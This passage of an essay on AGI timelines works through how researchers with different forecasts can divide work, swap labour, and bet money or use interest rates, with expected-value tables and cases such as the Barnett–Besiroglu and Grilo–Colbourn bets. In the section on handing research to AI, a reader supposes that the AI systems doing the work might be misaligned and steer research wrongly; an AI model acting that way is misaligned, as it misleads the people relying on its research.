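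As Delaney's advice to company staff and students implies, the people who work on early AGI needn't be the ones who most expect it. Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company would gain 6 units by choosing early work if AGI is early and lose 0.5 if it is late. Early work is then the better choice if the engineer's credence in early AGI is above about 8%. For a student who would gain 0.5 if AGI is early and lose 2 if it is late, the threshold is 80%. Whether each puts the chance of early AGI at 15% or 50%, the engineer should work on early AGI and the student on late AGI, so they can divide the work without agreeing on a forecast.

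Delaney also sorts several kinds of policy work by AGI timeline. Work on governance inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and work on US government policy matters on nearly all of them. Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more if AGI takes longer. A person's languages, contacts and citizenship may therefore determine which of these they work on, regardless of their forecast.

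He also points out that it is easier to move from early work to late work than the reverse. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, someone who spent five years on tests will have time to make a new plan, while someone who expected decades and finds they have one year won't. This favours early work for doubters who could do either. The exception is work that can't be rushed, such as building a community, where five lost years may be impossible to recover.

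### Work worth doing on either belief

The two researchers may find a project that suits them both. If its yield didn't depend on when AGI arrived, it would have to exceed 1.85 units to win over the doubtful researcher and 2.5 to win over the colleague. A compromise that yielded more if AGI is early could win over both with a lower yield if it is late. Suppose they took longer to design the tests, so that the methods would carry over to AI systems built on other principles. Suppose also that this yielded 3.5 units if AGI is early and 1.7 if it is late. The original tests would yield more than the compromise if AGI is early, and the theory would yield more if it is late. But the compromise has an expected value of 1.97 at a credence of 15% and 2.6 at 50%, so both researchers should prefer it to either of the original projects.

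A reader of Delaney's essay proposed looking for such projects with a table. Its rows would list specific kinds of work, its columns would list ranges of AGI dates, and each cell would rate the work's leverage as high, medium or low. Work that scored well in every column would be a good choice for someone very unsure about the date.

Preparation by governments may be worth supporting whether one expects AGI soon or later. In their conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil both wanted a sensible plan whichever of them is right, and they agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary for superintelligence to go well. Erdil supports this even though he expects full automation later than Kokotajlo does. A treaty takes years to negotiate, so even people who expect AGI in 2040 have reason to start on the groundwork now.

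Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for reforming institutions and for making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, resilience is useful because people will have to cope with powerful AI for a long time. It would also help if the colleague is right, provided it is built up soon enough and the AI is not too powerful for any such defence to work.

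The doubtful researcher's theory of goals might be useful on either timeline. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post from 2025, argues that AI systems may be able to finish research that humans have no time to complete. Even a very incomplete theory could help people direct those systems towards a promising line of work. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. The post applies this mainly to foundational subjects such as decision theory, which have few near-term uses.

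If AI could complete the theory in time to raise its early payoff from 1 unit to 3, the break-even credence would rise from 25% to 50%, and even the colleague would have no reason to prefer the tests. One sceptical reader of the post thought short timelines would make long-range research about ten times less useful. If that reduced the theory's value from 2 units to 0.2 when AGI is early, the break-even credence would fall to 21%. The doubtful researcher should keep to the theory in both cases, but the colleague's choice depends on how well the handover would work.

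Readers disagreed about who would hand research over to AI systems. One argued that AI companies' leaders would decide what their systems worked on, so researchers need to make their ideas credible to those leaders now. Another replied that outsiders could use the same systems as long as at least one company sold access to its best models. Others thought companies might keep their best models, or most of their computing power, for themselves once AI could do research on its own.

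The sceptical reader also warned that a mistaken theory could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that people who enjoy long-range research have an obvious motive to believe this argument. The doubtful researcher has that motive. Another reader objected that the AI systems doing the work might be misaligned. AI has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which makes handing work over to AI more plausible where people can check the result, but a theory of how learning systems acquire goals is much harder to check.

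For this reason, one commenter thought that people who expect AI assistance soon should first work out how to verify an approach and whether it is likely to succeed. The doubtful researcher could do this part next, before the sections that would take most of the ten years. They could write down what the theory has to explain, which experiments would refute it, and which approaches have already failed. Either an AI system in 2029 or a human successor in 2040 could use those notes.

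## Asking colleagues for labour and offering labour in return

A researcher who gives a theory only a 15% chance of being true might still help test it if a colleague offered something in return. Kokotajlo proposed a trade of this kind in November 2020. He asked other people for their working time and offered to repay it later with his own.

### Why money is a poor substitute

Suppose the colleague bets the doubtful researcher $10,000 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, and wins. By then the point of no return has probably passed, so the colleague can't use the money to change what happens. Kokotajlo put the value of such winnings at about zero, however good the odds. For the bet to be worthwhile to him, the other side would have to pay him in advance, which would make it a kind of loan.

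He also had little use for a modest sum, because he could already afford to continue his research and thought he would need a great deal more money to do much more good. A commenter on his first post pointed out that funders were already generous to people with even a vague plan for reducing the risk from early AGI. He lacked a better idea of what needed doing and people to do it.

Wentworth (2020) argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, a post that Kokotajlo linked to, that knowledge is hard to buy because a buyer who can't tell real experts from the many other people who claim expertise doesn't know whom to pay. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer immunised his family with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for that knowledge, but thousands of healers claimed to offer protection and he couldn't tell which method worked.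 One reader of the post added that plans for reducing AI risk often differ in expected value by factors of ten or more, and that a new consideration can turn a good plan into a harmful one. The same reader took seriously the opposite strategy of gathering money and power now and hoping that the right course becomes obvious in the crisis.

Hiring help is also hard. Kokotajlo had heard from several people that hiring does more harm than good unless the new person is very capable and shares the employer's goals, though he wasn't sure they were right. Most of the people he knew who met both conditions disagreed with him about what was needed, and a salary wouldn't have changed their minds.

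Evidence from medicine suggests that paying established scientists to change direction is expensive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs grant competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the one NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers used scientists' decisions about whether to enter to estimate that they would have to expect about $4 million before they changed their research by 30%.

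That money is for research, not salary, and a biomedical scientist with a specialised laboratory probably finds switching harder than an AI researcher does. Myers also found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A change that faded after five years would have lasted long enough for Kokotajlo, but he had far less than $4 million to spend.

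### The exchange in numbers

In the original offer, a colleague with longer timelines would spend five years acting as if Kokotajlo's were correct, and Kokotajlo would then act as if theirs were. He reduced the commitment in his second post. The colleague would give x% of their working hours for five years to projects Kokotajlo chose, and he would then give x% of his, for the rest of his life, to projects they chose. Both could add constraints, for instance that the work suit their abilities.

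Suppose the two researchers make this trade full-time. The doubtful researcher works for the colleague for five years, and the colleague works for 20 years in return, starting in 2032, but only if the point of no return has not come. For simplicity, assume that each researcher's credence that the point of no return will have come by the end of 2031 equals their credence in AGI by then. The doubtful researcher then expects to receive 0.85 × 20 = 17 years of labour for the five, and the colleague expects to give 0.5 × 20 = 10. Both could think the trade is good, and the ratios would be the same if they traded only a tenth of their time.

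The colleague expects to give two years of work for each year of help received, so they gain only if an hour of help now is worth more than two hours of their own work after 2031. If the help is useful only when AGI comes early, which the colleague considers 50% likely, an hour of it must be worth more than four hours of that later work in that case.

The payoffs from the running example can be used to find terms that would suit both. The doubtful researcher estimates that switching from the theory to the tests loses 1.85 − 1.45 = 0.4 units, while the colleague estimates that it gains 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 unit. Suppose each year the colleague actually repays does 0.1 units of good by the doubtful researcher's estimate and loses 0.1 by the colleague's. A promised year may not be repaid, so it is worth 0.085 units to the doubtful researcher and is an expected loss of 0.05 to the colleague. The doubtful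 researcher should therefore ask for at least 0.4/0.085, or 4.7 years, and the colleague should promise at most 1/0.05, or 20 years.

The range narrows quickly if the doubtful researcher works less well on a premise they don't believe:

| Loss of effectiveness on the tests | Fewest years the doubtful researcher should accept | Most years the colleague should promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 20 |
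| 10% | 6.4 | 15 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 10 |
| 30% | 9.8 | 5 |

If the loss is more than about 23%, no length of repayment suits both sides. That limit doesn't depend on the figure of 0.1, as long as a repaid year is worth as much to the side that receives it as to the side that gives it.

Shah's guess of a 10- to 100-fold loss in effectiveness, which he applied to both sides of the trade, is far beyond this limit. If both researchers were only a tenth as effective on each other's projects, the colleague would give up an expected 10 years of their own work for help equivalent to half a year. For the colleague to benefit, an hour of fully effective help would have to be worth more than 20 times an hour of their later work, instead of twice. The doubtful researcher would give up five years and expect the equivalent of 1.7 in return. Even offering help with nothing in return would be a mistake, because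 after a tenfold loss the help would do less good than the researcher's own work on the theory, no matter when AGI arrives.

### How people responded

When Kokotajlo proposed the labour swap, he called it "probably too big an ask" and thought it might work only with someone he already got along with, and if they respected each other's work. Nobody who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted it. Shah refused because of the loss of effectiveness. An AI safety researcher on LessWrong also criticised the swap. Kokotajlo agreed with the criticism but felt encouraged to try his other ideas, such as paying people to discuss timelines with him.

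Another LessWrong commenter thought that many of Kokotajlo's proposals made it hard for the parties to trust each other and to tell what the trade was worth, which depended heavily on the other person's beliefs about both timelines and impact. The commenter asked what timeline would make someone indifferent to the offer, assuming that anyone with a longer one would find it attractive. Kokotajlo hoped that both sides could find versions they liked, even if they had to judge by intuition.

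The commenter's assumption holds for a money bet, which looks better the more confident a person is of winning, but it can fail for labour. If the colleague promised five years of repayment, the doubtful researcher would lose 0.4 units by switching and expect 0.425 back, so they should just about accept. Someone who gave early AGI a 10% chance would be more confident of repayment, but would also think the tests a greater waste of time. They would lose 0.6 units and expect only 0.45 back. A convinced researcher may get better terms from people who are moderately doubtful than from those who think early AGI very unlikely.

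Another commenter suggested using money after all, to hire people who were undecided between short and long timelines, or who had relevant graduate degrees and would enjoy the work but worried about the pay. The commenter's own price was probably too high. Kokotajlo replied that he mainly wanted to trade with people whose worldview was similar to his, because they were more likely to end up doing the work he thought most valuable.

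### Whether the repayment would be worth anything

The doubtful researcher's estimate of 17 years of repayment may be too high, because AGI could arrive in 2036, four or five years into the repayment, and make the colleague's labour much less useful. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raises a similar worry about people who sign away their wealth before AGI and can't earn it back by working afterwards. The doubtful researcher puts a 40% chance on AGI arriving in the fifteen years after 2031. If they spread that chance evenly over the fifteen years and count only repayment made before AGI, they should expect about 12 useful years instead of 17.

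The colleague might also have done the same work without a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses exchanges between people with different moral views, such as a vegetarian who donates to fight poverty because a friend gives up meat. The two researchers differ in their forecasts rather than their morals, but they face the same problems of trust. Each needs "factual trust" that the other will do what they promised, and "counterfactual trust" that the other wouldn't have done it anyway. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, the colleague may have become doubtful too and be looking for long-range research. The colleague would then lose nothing by working on the theory, but the doubtful researcher would have given five years of work in exchange for help they could have had without the deal.

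If the colleague is still convinced in 2032, returning the labour is a sacrifice at a bad time. Had someone accepted Kokotajlo's offer in November 2020, he would have started returning the labour in November 2025. A year later, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at more than 50%. He would have owed part of his time to work that assumed a later date, during the years he considered most urgent.

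A colleague in this position may be tempted to default, and could have moral reasons to. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's reputation, then under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, a person should break it whenever that does more good. Researchers who chose their careers by estimating how much good they could do may find this reasoning hard to reject.

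### Terms that could work

The two researchers could begin with, say, 10% of their time, or half a day a week. Over five years, the doubtful researcher would give six months of work. After three months, both would know how well the doubtful researcher works on the tests, and they could stop if the loss was more than about 20%. Half a day a week is too little for work that needs long concentration, so they might prefer one full month a year.

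They should also pick a project that both think is worth doing. The slower, more adaptable version of the tests had a higher expected value than the theory even at a credence of 15%, so the doubtful researcher would not need labour in return for doing it. If they can't find such a project, the next best choice is work that the colleague has already specified, because the researcher's doubt would harm it least.

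The terms should be in writing and set a fixed date for the colleague to begin returning the labour. If the colleague owed nothing once the point of no return had passed, they would benefit from deciding that it had. Kokotajlo saw the same flaw in another of his ideas, which was to pay someone now for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right, if they later came to agree with him. The other person would have a reason to decide that he was wrong. It would be simpler for the colleague to start on 1 January 2032, whether or not the point of no return has passed. If it is too late to affect the outcome by then, the colleague loses little by working on the theory.

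No court would force the colleague to do research. Ord suggests that each party put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal, much as an actor who walks out of a film risks losing money. A commenter on *Trade between altruists with different AI timelines*, a forum post about exchanging donations in this way, thought the deal might be too risky for the person who pays first unless it was enforced almost as strictly as a bank loan. But very strict enforcement could remove the advantage of dealing with a friend. People in the same small field can rely partly on reputation, which is another reason to trade with a colleague rather than a stranger.

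They also need a rule for what happens when either of them changes their mind. Kokotajlo told Shah in 2020 that he had formed his shorter timelines mostly in the previous six months, and that a year or two earlier he would have put the median 20 to 25 years away. He took this as evidence that he could change back. In Ord's example, either friend can end the deal at any time and release both, which is fair because both do their part at the same time. In the labour swap, the doubtful researcher works first, so the colleague could leave in 2032 after receiving everything. A fairer rule would let either person stop at any time but still require the colleague to repay work already done, at four months for each month in the 20-year version. If the doubtful researcher became convinced in 2028, they would do the tests for their own reasons, so the debt should stop growing.

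They can't postpone the agreement until they know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain. If AGI has arrived by 2032, the colleague will have little use for help. If it hasn't, the doubtful researcher will have no reason to trade five years of labour that have already passed.

### Trading places at the same time

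A simultaneous swap avoids the debt. In *Timeline Swapping*, kaseyshibayama imagines a highly experienced machine-learning researcher who thinks the critical period is 20 to 30 years away and spends much of her time building a community. A less skilled newcomer thinks the critical period has already begun and might take a job that is useful now but teaches him little. If each acted on the other's timelines, the experienced researcher would do the urgent work and the newcomer would build skills for later.

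Suppose a researcher puts the chance of early AGI at 15% and her colleague puts it at 50%. By moving to urgent work, she would do 4 units more good if AGI is early and 1 unit less if it is late. By moving to long-term work, he would do 1 unit less good if AGI is early and 0.8 more if it is late. By their own estimates, neither should move alone. If both move, together they do 3 units more good if AGI is early and 0.2 less if it is late, an expected gain of 0.28 units by her estimate and 1.4 by his.

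This version needs much less trust because each researcher can see within weeks whether the other has moved. But it works only if their skills differ in the right way. If the convinced researcher is more experienced, each may already be in the right job.

### Why a convinced colleague is worth more than a hired one

Someone who works on the tests in return for money or future labour may still put less into them than someone who believes in the work. Carpenter and Gong (2016) tested this in *Motivating Agents* by randomly assigning people to work for organisations whose missions they shared or opposed. According to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, people assigned to the political candidate they opposed did 43% less work. That is slightly more than the 40% loss at which the tests stop being the better project even at a credence of 50%. But a researcher who doubts near-term AGI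 doesn't oppose preventing a catastrophe, so I expect a smaller loss.

Performance pay raised the mismatched workers' output by 86%, enough to close most of the gap, but raised the matched workers' output by only 13%. Money can therefore replace belief when an employer can count what people produce. The colleague could pay for each completed test, but would struggle to pay someone for noticing that a test measures the wrong thing. It might also become clear which tests mattered only when it was too late to reward the work.

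Besley and Ghatak argue in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* that people who share an organisation's mission need weaker incentives. They add that hiring such people can make an organisation resistant to innovation. A team in which everyone expects AGI by 2031 might be slow to change its plans if progress stalled, so one member who doubts that forecast could be useful.

For most of the work, however, the colleague would do better with someone who had come to share the forecast. If an unconvinced researcher works on the tests at 80% effectiveness and accepts the minimum of 8.1 years' labour in return, the colleague's expected gain is only about 0.09 units. If the arguments convinced the researcher, who then worked at full effectiveness, the colleague would gain the whole unit and owe no labour in return.

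## Betting money on AI timelines

The two researchers could also bet money on who is right. They would first have to agree on what would count as AGI arriving, and may discover that they meant different things by it. The prospect of losing gives both of them a reason to forecast carefully, and a large stake suggests that a person believes what they say. AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to believers in early AGI in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). Barnett explained in a comment that people who make radical claims should "put their money where their mouths are".

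### What betting odds reveal

Someone who will risk at most $15 to win $85 if an event happens seems to give it a 15% chance. This inference works for a coin toss because a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey dealt with this condition in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He thought measuring belief by betting odds was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many and because some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. His own method starts from propositions he called ethically neutral, meaning that their truth makes no difference, in itself, to how good a person considers the world. The result of a coin toss is ethically neutral for nearly everyone, but the arrival of AGI is not.

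Suppose a dollar is worth m times as much to the colleague if AGI arrives by the end of 2031 as it is if AGI doesn't. With a credence of p, the colleague should risk L dollars to win W dollars when

p × m × W > (1 − p) × L

If money is worth as much after AGI as it would be without it (m = 1), a colleague who gives early AGI a 50% chance should risk up to $100 to win $100. If it is worth a tenth as much (m = 0.1), they should risk no more than $10, and anyone who inferred their credence from those odds would put it at 9%, below the doubtful researcher's 15%. The doubtful researcher's odds would be misleading too. If money after AGI is also worth a tenth as much to them, they should be willing to risk $100 to win as little as $1.80. The two could still bet, for instance with $5 from the colleague against $100 from the doubtful researcher, but a stranger would conclude from those terms that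 both think early AGI very unlikely.

If m is zero, as it roughly was for Kokotajlo in 2020, no odds would make the bet worth taking. But m can also be above 1. If AGI made human labour nearly worthless but people kept their property, savings would matter more than they do now, and the odds would overstate the colleague's credence.

People also choose odds to attract attention. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Financially, the bet makes sense only for someone more than 91% confident that it will. But the engineer had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety, couldn't afford a large stake, and offered 10:1 odds to make the bet interesting.

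### Why a loan is better than a bet paid in advance

Even if money will be worthless after AGI, a believer and a doubter can still bet on it by having the doubter pay first. The believer can use the money while it still matters, and repays it with a premium if the world is still normal on an agreed date. Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, have a bet of this kind that ends on 1 January 2030.

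Suppose the doubtful researcher pays the colleague $1 now and receives X dollars after T years, but only if AGI has not arrived. They could instead have invested the dollar at an interest rate of r and had (1 + r)^T. With a credence of p in AGI by then, they should accept only if

(1 − p) × X ≥ (1 + r)^T

so the least they should ask for is

X = (1 + r)^T / (1 − p)

At 5% interest over five years, a researcher with a credence of 15% breaks even if the colleague agrees to repay 1.28/0.85, or 1.50 times the stake. The colleague should be willing to repay more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why with an example in a forum post from January 2023. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year should be willing to borrow $10 now and owe $20 then, because they see only a 50% chance of having to repay it. By the same reasoning, a colleague at 50% who also discounts money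 by 5% a year should agree to repay up to 2.55 times the stake after five years. Any repayment between 1.50 and 2.55 times the stake leaves both better off than no bet.

But the colleague would be even better off with a bank loan. If they borrowed $10,000 at 5%, they would owe about $12,800 after five years, compared with $15,000 under the bet. The loan and the bet give them the same money now, and if AGI has made money worthless, neither debt matters. The bank is cheaper because it doesn't charge for the possibility that AGI will cancel the debt. The bet has an advantage only if AGI arrives, courts still enforce debts and the colleague still cares about money.

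The formula also assumes that the doubtful researcher's investments would keep their value after AGI. Human extinction would wipe out those investments anyway, so in a bet on extinction the researcher could accept 1.28, although the bet would then only match the loan.

A bet paid in advance is therefore useful mainly to people who can't borrow cheaply. At the 1.50 minimum, it costs the colleague the same as a loan at about 8.5% a year. Someone with a steady salary can probably find a better rate, but someone who can only borrow at 10% would do better with the bet.

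### The bet on human survival to the end of 2027

In 2024, Vasco Grilo bet Greg Colbourn €10,000 that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He hoped to raise money for it by betting with someone very worried about AI. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million.

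In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, as his side of the bet. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028, and Grilo planned to direct it to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

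We can infer very little from these terms about how small Grilo thinks the risk is. He estimated that shares would grow by 20% after inflation over the same period, so the bet was worthwhile if he had at least a 60% chance of being repaid double. By that calculation, someone who put the chance of extinction at one in three could have taken his side. Grilo's main worry was whether Colbourn would pay, and he expected to receive about 90% of the potential benefit.

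Doubling the money in three years and eight months amounts to an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, argued that Colbourn would have done strictly better to borrow €10,000 for PauseAI and repay about €15,000, or to donate the money himself. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral if the lender failed. By January 2028 he would have owed about €14,200 at a constant 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%. Both are well below €20,000 plus inflation, so his limited access to credit explains only part of his decision.

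Colbourn had other reasons to accept. He thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same donation in 2028, and he expected his high-risk investments to more than double if humanity survived. His main motive was to show how serious he was. He would consider the bet a success if it persuaded even one more person to worry about AI as much as he did.

For this reason, one critic thought the bet was slightly harmful. If people accept poor financial terms for publicity, their bets reveal less about their beliefs. Colbourn's willingness to pay shows that he cares about the cause, but he would have had a similar motive at a credence of 30%. He also thought a bet with a friend of the cause sent a weaker signal, and would have preferred an opponent who wanted to accelerate AI.

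Collateral was difficult to arrange. Colbourn was prepared to bet up to $250,000 in total, and discussed several ways to guarantee payment with people who might take the other side:

- his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake but couldn't expect strangers to rely on
- a contract secured on his house, which he had been told a court probably wouldn't enforce
- an escrow account, which both sides would have to trust and which would tie up his money
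- an automated contract holding cryptocurrency, which would need far more collateral than the bet was worth in case prices crashed

Better collateral makes the bet safer for the doubter but less useful to the believer. A believer who can lock up €20,000 until 2028 could instead give that money to PauseAI today. A commenter made this point to Colbourn, who answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving beyond the next five years.

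Without collateral, the doubter has to trust someone who may have strong reasons to default. Another commenter noted that a person who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed might reasonably spend everything trying to save it and worry about their reputation only if they survived. Colbourn rejected this as the kind of short-term thinking that had created the danger.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

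Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in April 2022 in response to a forum post that called for leaders of the effective altruism community to sound an alarm about short timelines. The post gave a probability of more than 30% to AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a fixed date. Barnett later reviewed each of them:

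| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing gives 25%, and scores were rising quickly |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ operations or hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would reach this in about 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
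| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive well over this distance in their lives |

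They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500.

At even odds, the bet made sense only for someone who thought it more than 50% likely that at least two of the milestones would occur by 2026. At 3:1, the threshold was 75%. A critic pointed out that someone could agree with the original post's 30% chance of dangerous AI and still turn down both bets. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who accepted the 30% figure should consider the milestones much more likely.

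The bet was also easier for takers to win than it may have looked. If each milestone had a 30% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the chance of no more than one would be

0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 33%

Someone who thought each item on the list improbable should therefore still have expected Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. Treating the milestones as independent makes the 33% somewhat too low, because progress on one usually went with progress on others. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at 3:1 odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to make it worthwhile.

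One reader wondered whether the small number of takers showed that people didn't believe in short timelines. Barnett thought few people had noticed how weak the benchmarks were. The terms were also poor for anyone who expected money to lose its value. Even someone certain to win the 2030 bet would have earned only 33% on their stake over nearly eight years, less than another commenter expected from an index fund.

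Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both well before the deadlines. Because they settled early, the money was still useful. One of the winners promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

### What losing the bet changed

In mid-2022, when an AI system did much better on MATH than earlier systems, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50% and the 2030 bet to 25%. But his median date for AGI moved by only a few years. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, rather than that AI was surprisingly good at mathematics. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he downloaded the problems he found many of them simple. The earlier record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model.

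The larger change came at the end of that year. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) gave a median of 2047 and a most likely year of about 2035 for transformative AI, which he defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He later said his previous median had been about 2070. Experience with ChatGPT and other language models had convinced him that they were closer to reliable reasoning than he had believed. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and decided he had underestimated how much companies might spend on training. He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He also gave some weight to almost everyone else moving towards earlier dates.

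None of these reasons depended on who won the bet. A reader argued that, since Barnett had conceded, he should accept that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, because he saw many ways impressive software could exist for years before it transformed people's lives. Passing two of the milestones was much weaker evidence that AGI would arrive soon than failing nearly all of them would have been that it wouldn't.

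Some believers in early AGI thought the physical milestones were bad tests for a different reason. The post that prompted the bet described a hypothetical AI that was extremely good at writing software but understood the physical world little better than AI did in 2022. It could improve itself to a dangerous level while self-driving cars still made mistakes. A reader who looked back some years later found that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the dishwasher and driving ones. A believer would have expected this pattern, but so would Barnett, who always thought there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy.

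The bet did make Barnett examine his predictions. He was "quite shocked" that he hadn't noticed the poor reasoning behind almost every one of them. Besides misjudging the tests, he had made a careless mistake in adjusting one condition for inflation.

### Interest rates as a bet on timelines

The colleague could also bet in financial markets, where other investors would take the opposite side without needing to trust them. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. Their argument uses a standard formula named after the same Frank Ramsey:

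r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the risk of death, g is the expected growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If people expect to be much richer soon, or to be dead, they have less reason to save, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

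The authors also calculated how particular timelines would affect real interest rates. They assumed that transformative AI would either raise growth to 30% a year or, with 15% probability, cause extinction. On those assumptions, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, similar to the colleague's credence in AGI, would raise 30-year real rates by 13 percentage points. A 45% chance by 2043 would raise them by about 3. The doubtful researcher gives AGI about a 47% chance by 2043, so the argument also counts against their timelines if they expect AGI to have such large effects. At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. The authors concluded that either transformative AI was probably not near or investors were badly wrong.

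Anyone who thinks investors are wrong can bet that rates will rise by short-selling long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates go up. This avoids the main problem with betting against a friend, because the bet pays out when investors change their minds, which may be years before AGI arrives. It fails if AI takes over too suddenly for them to do so. Buying shares in AI companies is a less reliable bet. In the paper that followed the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while the risk of extinction makes shares less valuable.

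Rates have since risen. In July 2026, the 30-year real yield reached 2.97%, according to Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026), the highest since the US Treasury reintroduced the bond in 2010. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would have lost roughly a quarter of its price over that period, so someone who bet against such a fund may have made money, depending on the cost of holding the position.

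It is much less clear that they would have been right about AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. Borrowing to build data centres may also have contributed. An analysis reported in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) found that ten-year yields rose by 0.038 percentage points more on days when large technology companies announced new bonds than on other days. A bet that paid off because of this borrowing would be a bet on AI spending, which could stay high for years without producing AGI.

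A more serious objection is that good news about AI seems to lower interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

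In the simplest economic model, this would mean that investors expected slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that are compatible with faster growth. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is correct, but do suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously. If nobody knows whether that belief raises or lowers interest rates, a low rate is weak evidence that AGI is far away, and short-selling bonds is a poor way for the colleague to bet that it is near.

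There is better evidence that people save less when they expect to die early. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But an individual diagnosis is far more certain than any forecast of AGI, and many investors may not have considered that AI could shorten their lives.

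### Writing a useful bet

The most useful bet for the two researchers would help them decide what to work on. It should end early, for example in December 2027, when money will probably still matter and they will still have time to change projects. It therefore has to be about a proxy, meaning an earlier event that is more likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2031.

Suppose they choose a test of whether AI can plan and complete, without human help, a research project that would take a skilled person three months. They agree beforehand that AI has an 80% chance of passing if AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, and a 20% chance if it won't. The doubtful researcher then expects a pass with a probability of

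0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%

and the colleague with a probability of 50%. If the colleague stakes $400 against $600, each expects to gain about $100.

The result would also move both credences:

| | Before the test | If AI passes | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful researcher | 15% | 41% | 4% |
| Colleague | 50% | 80% | 20% |

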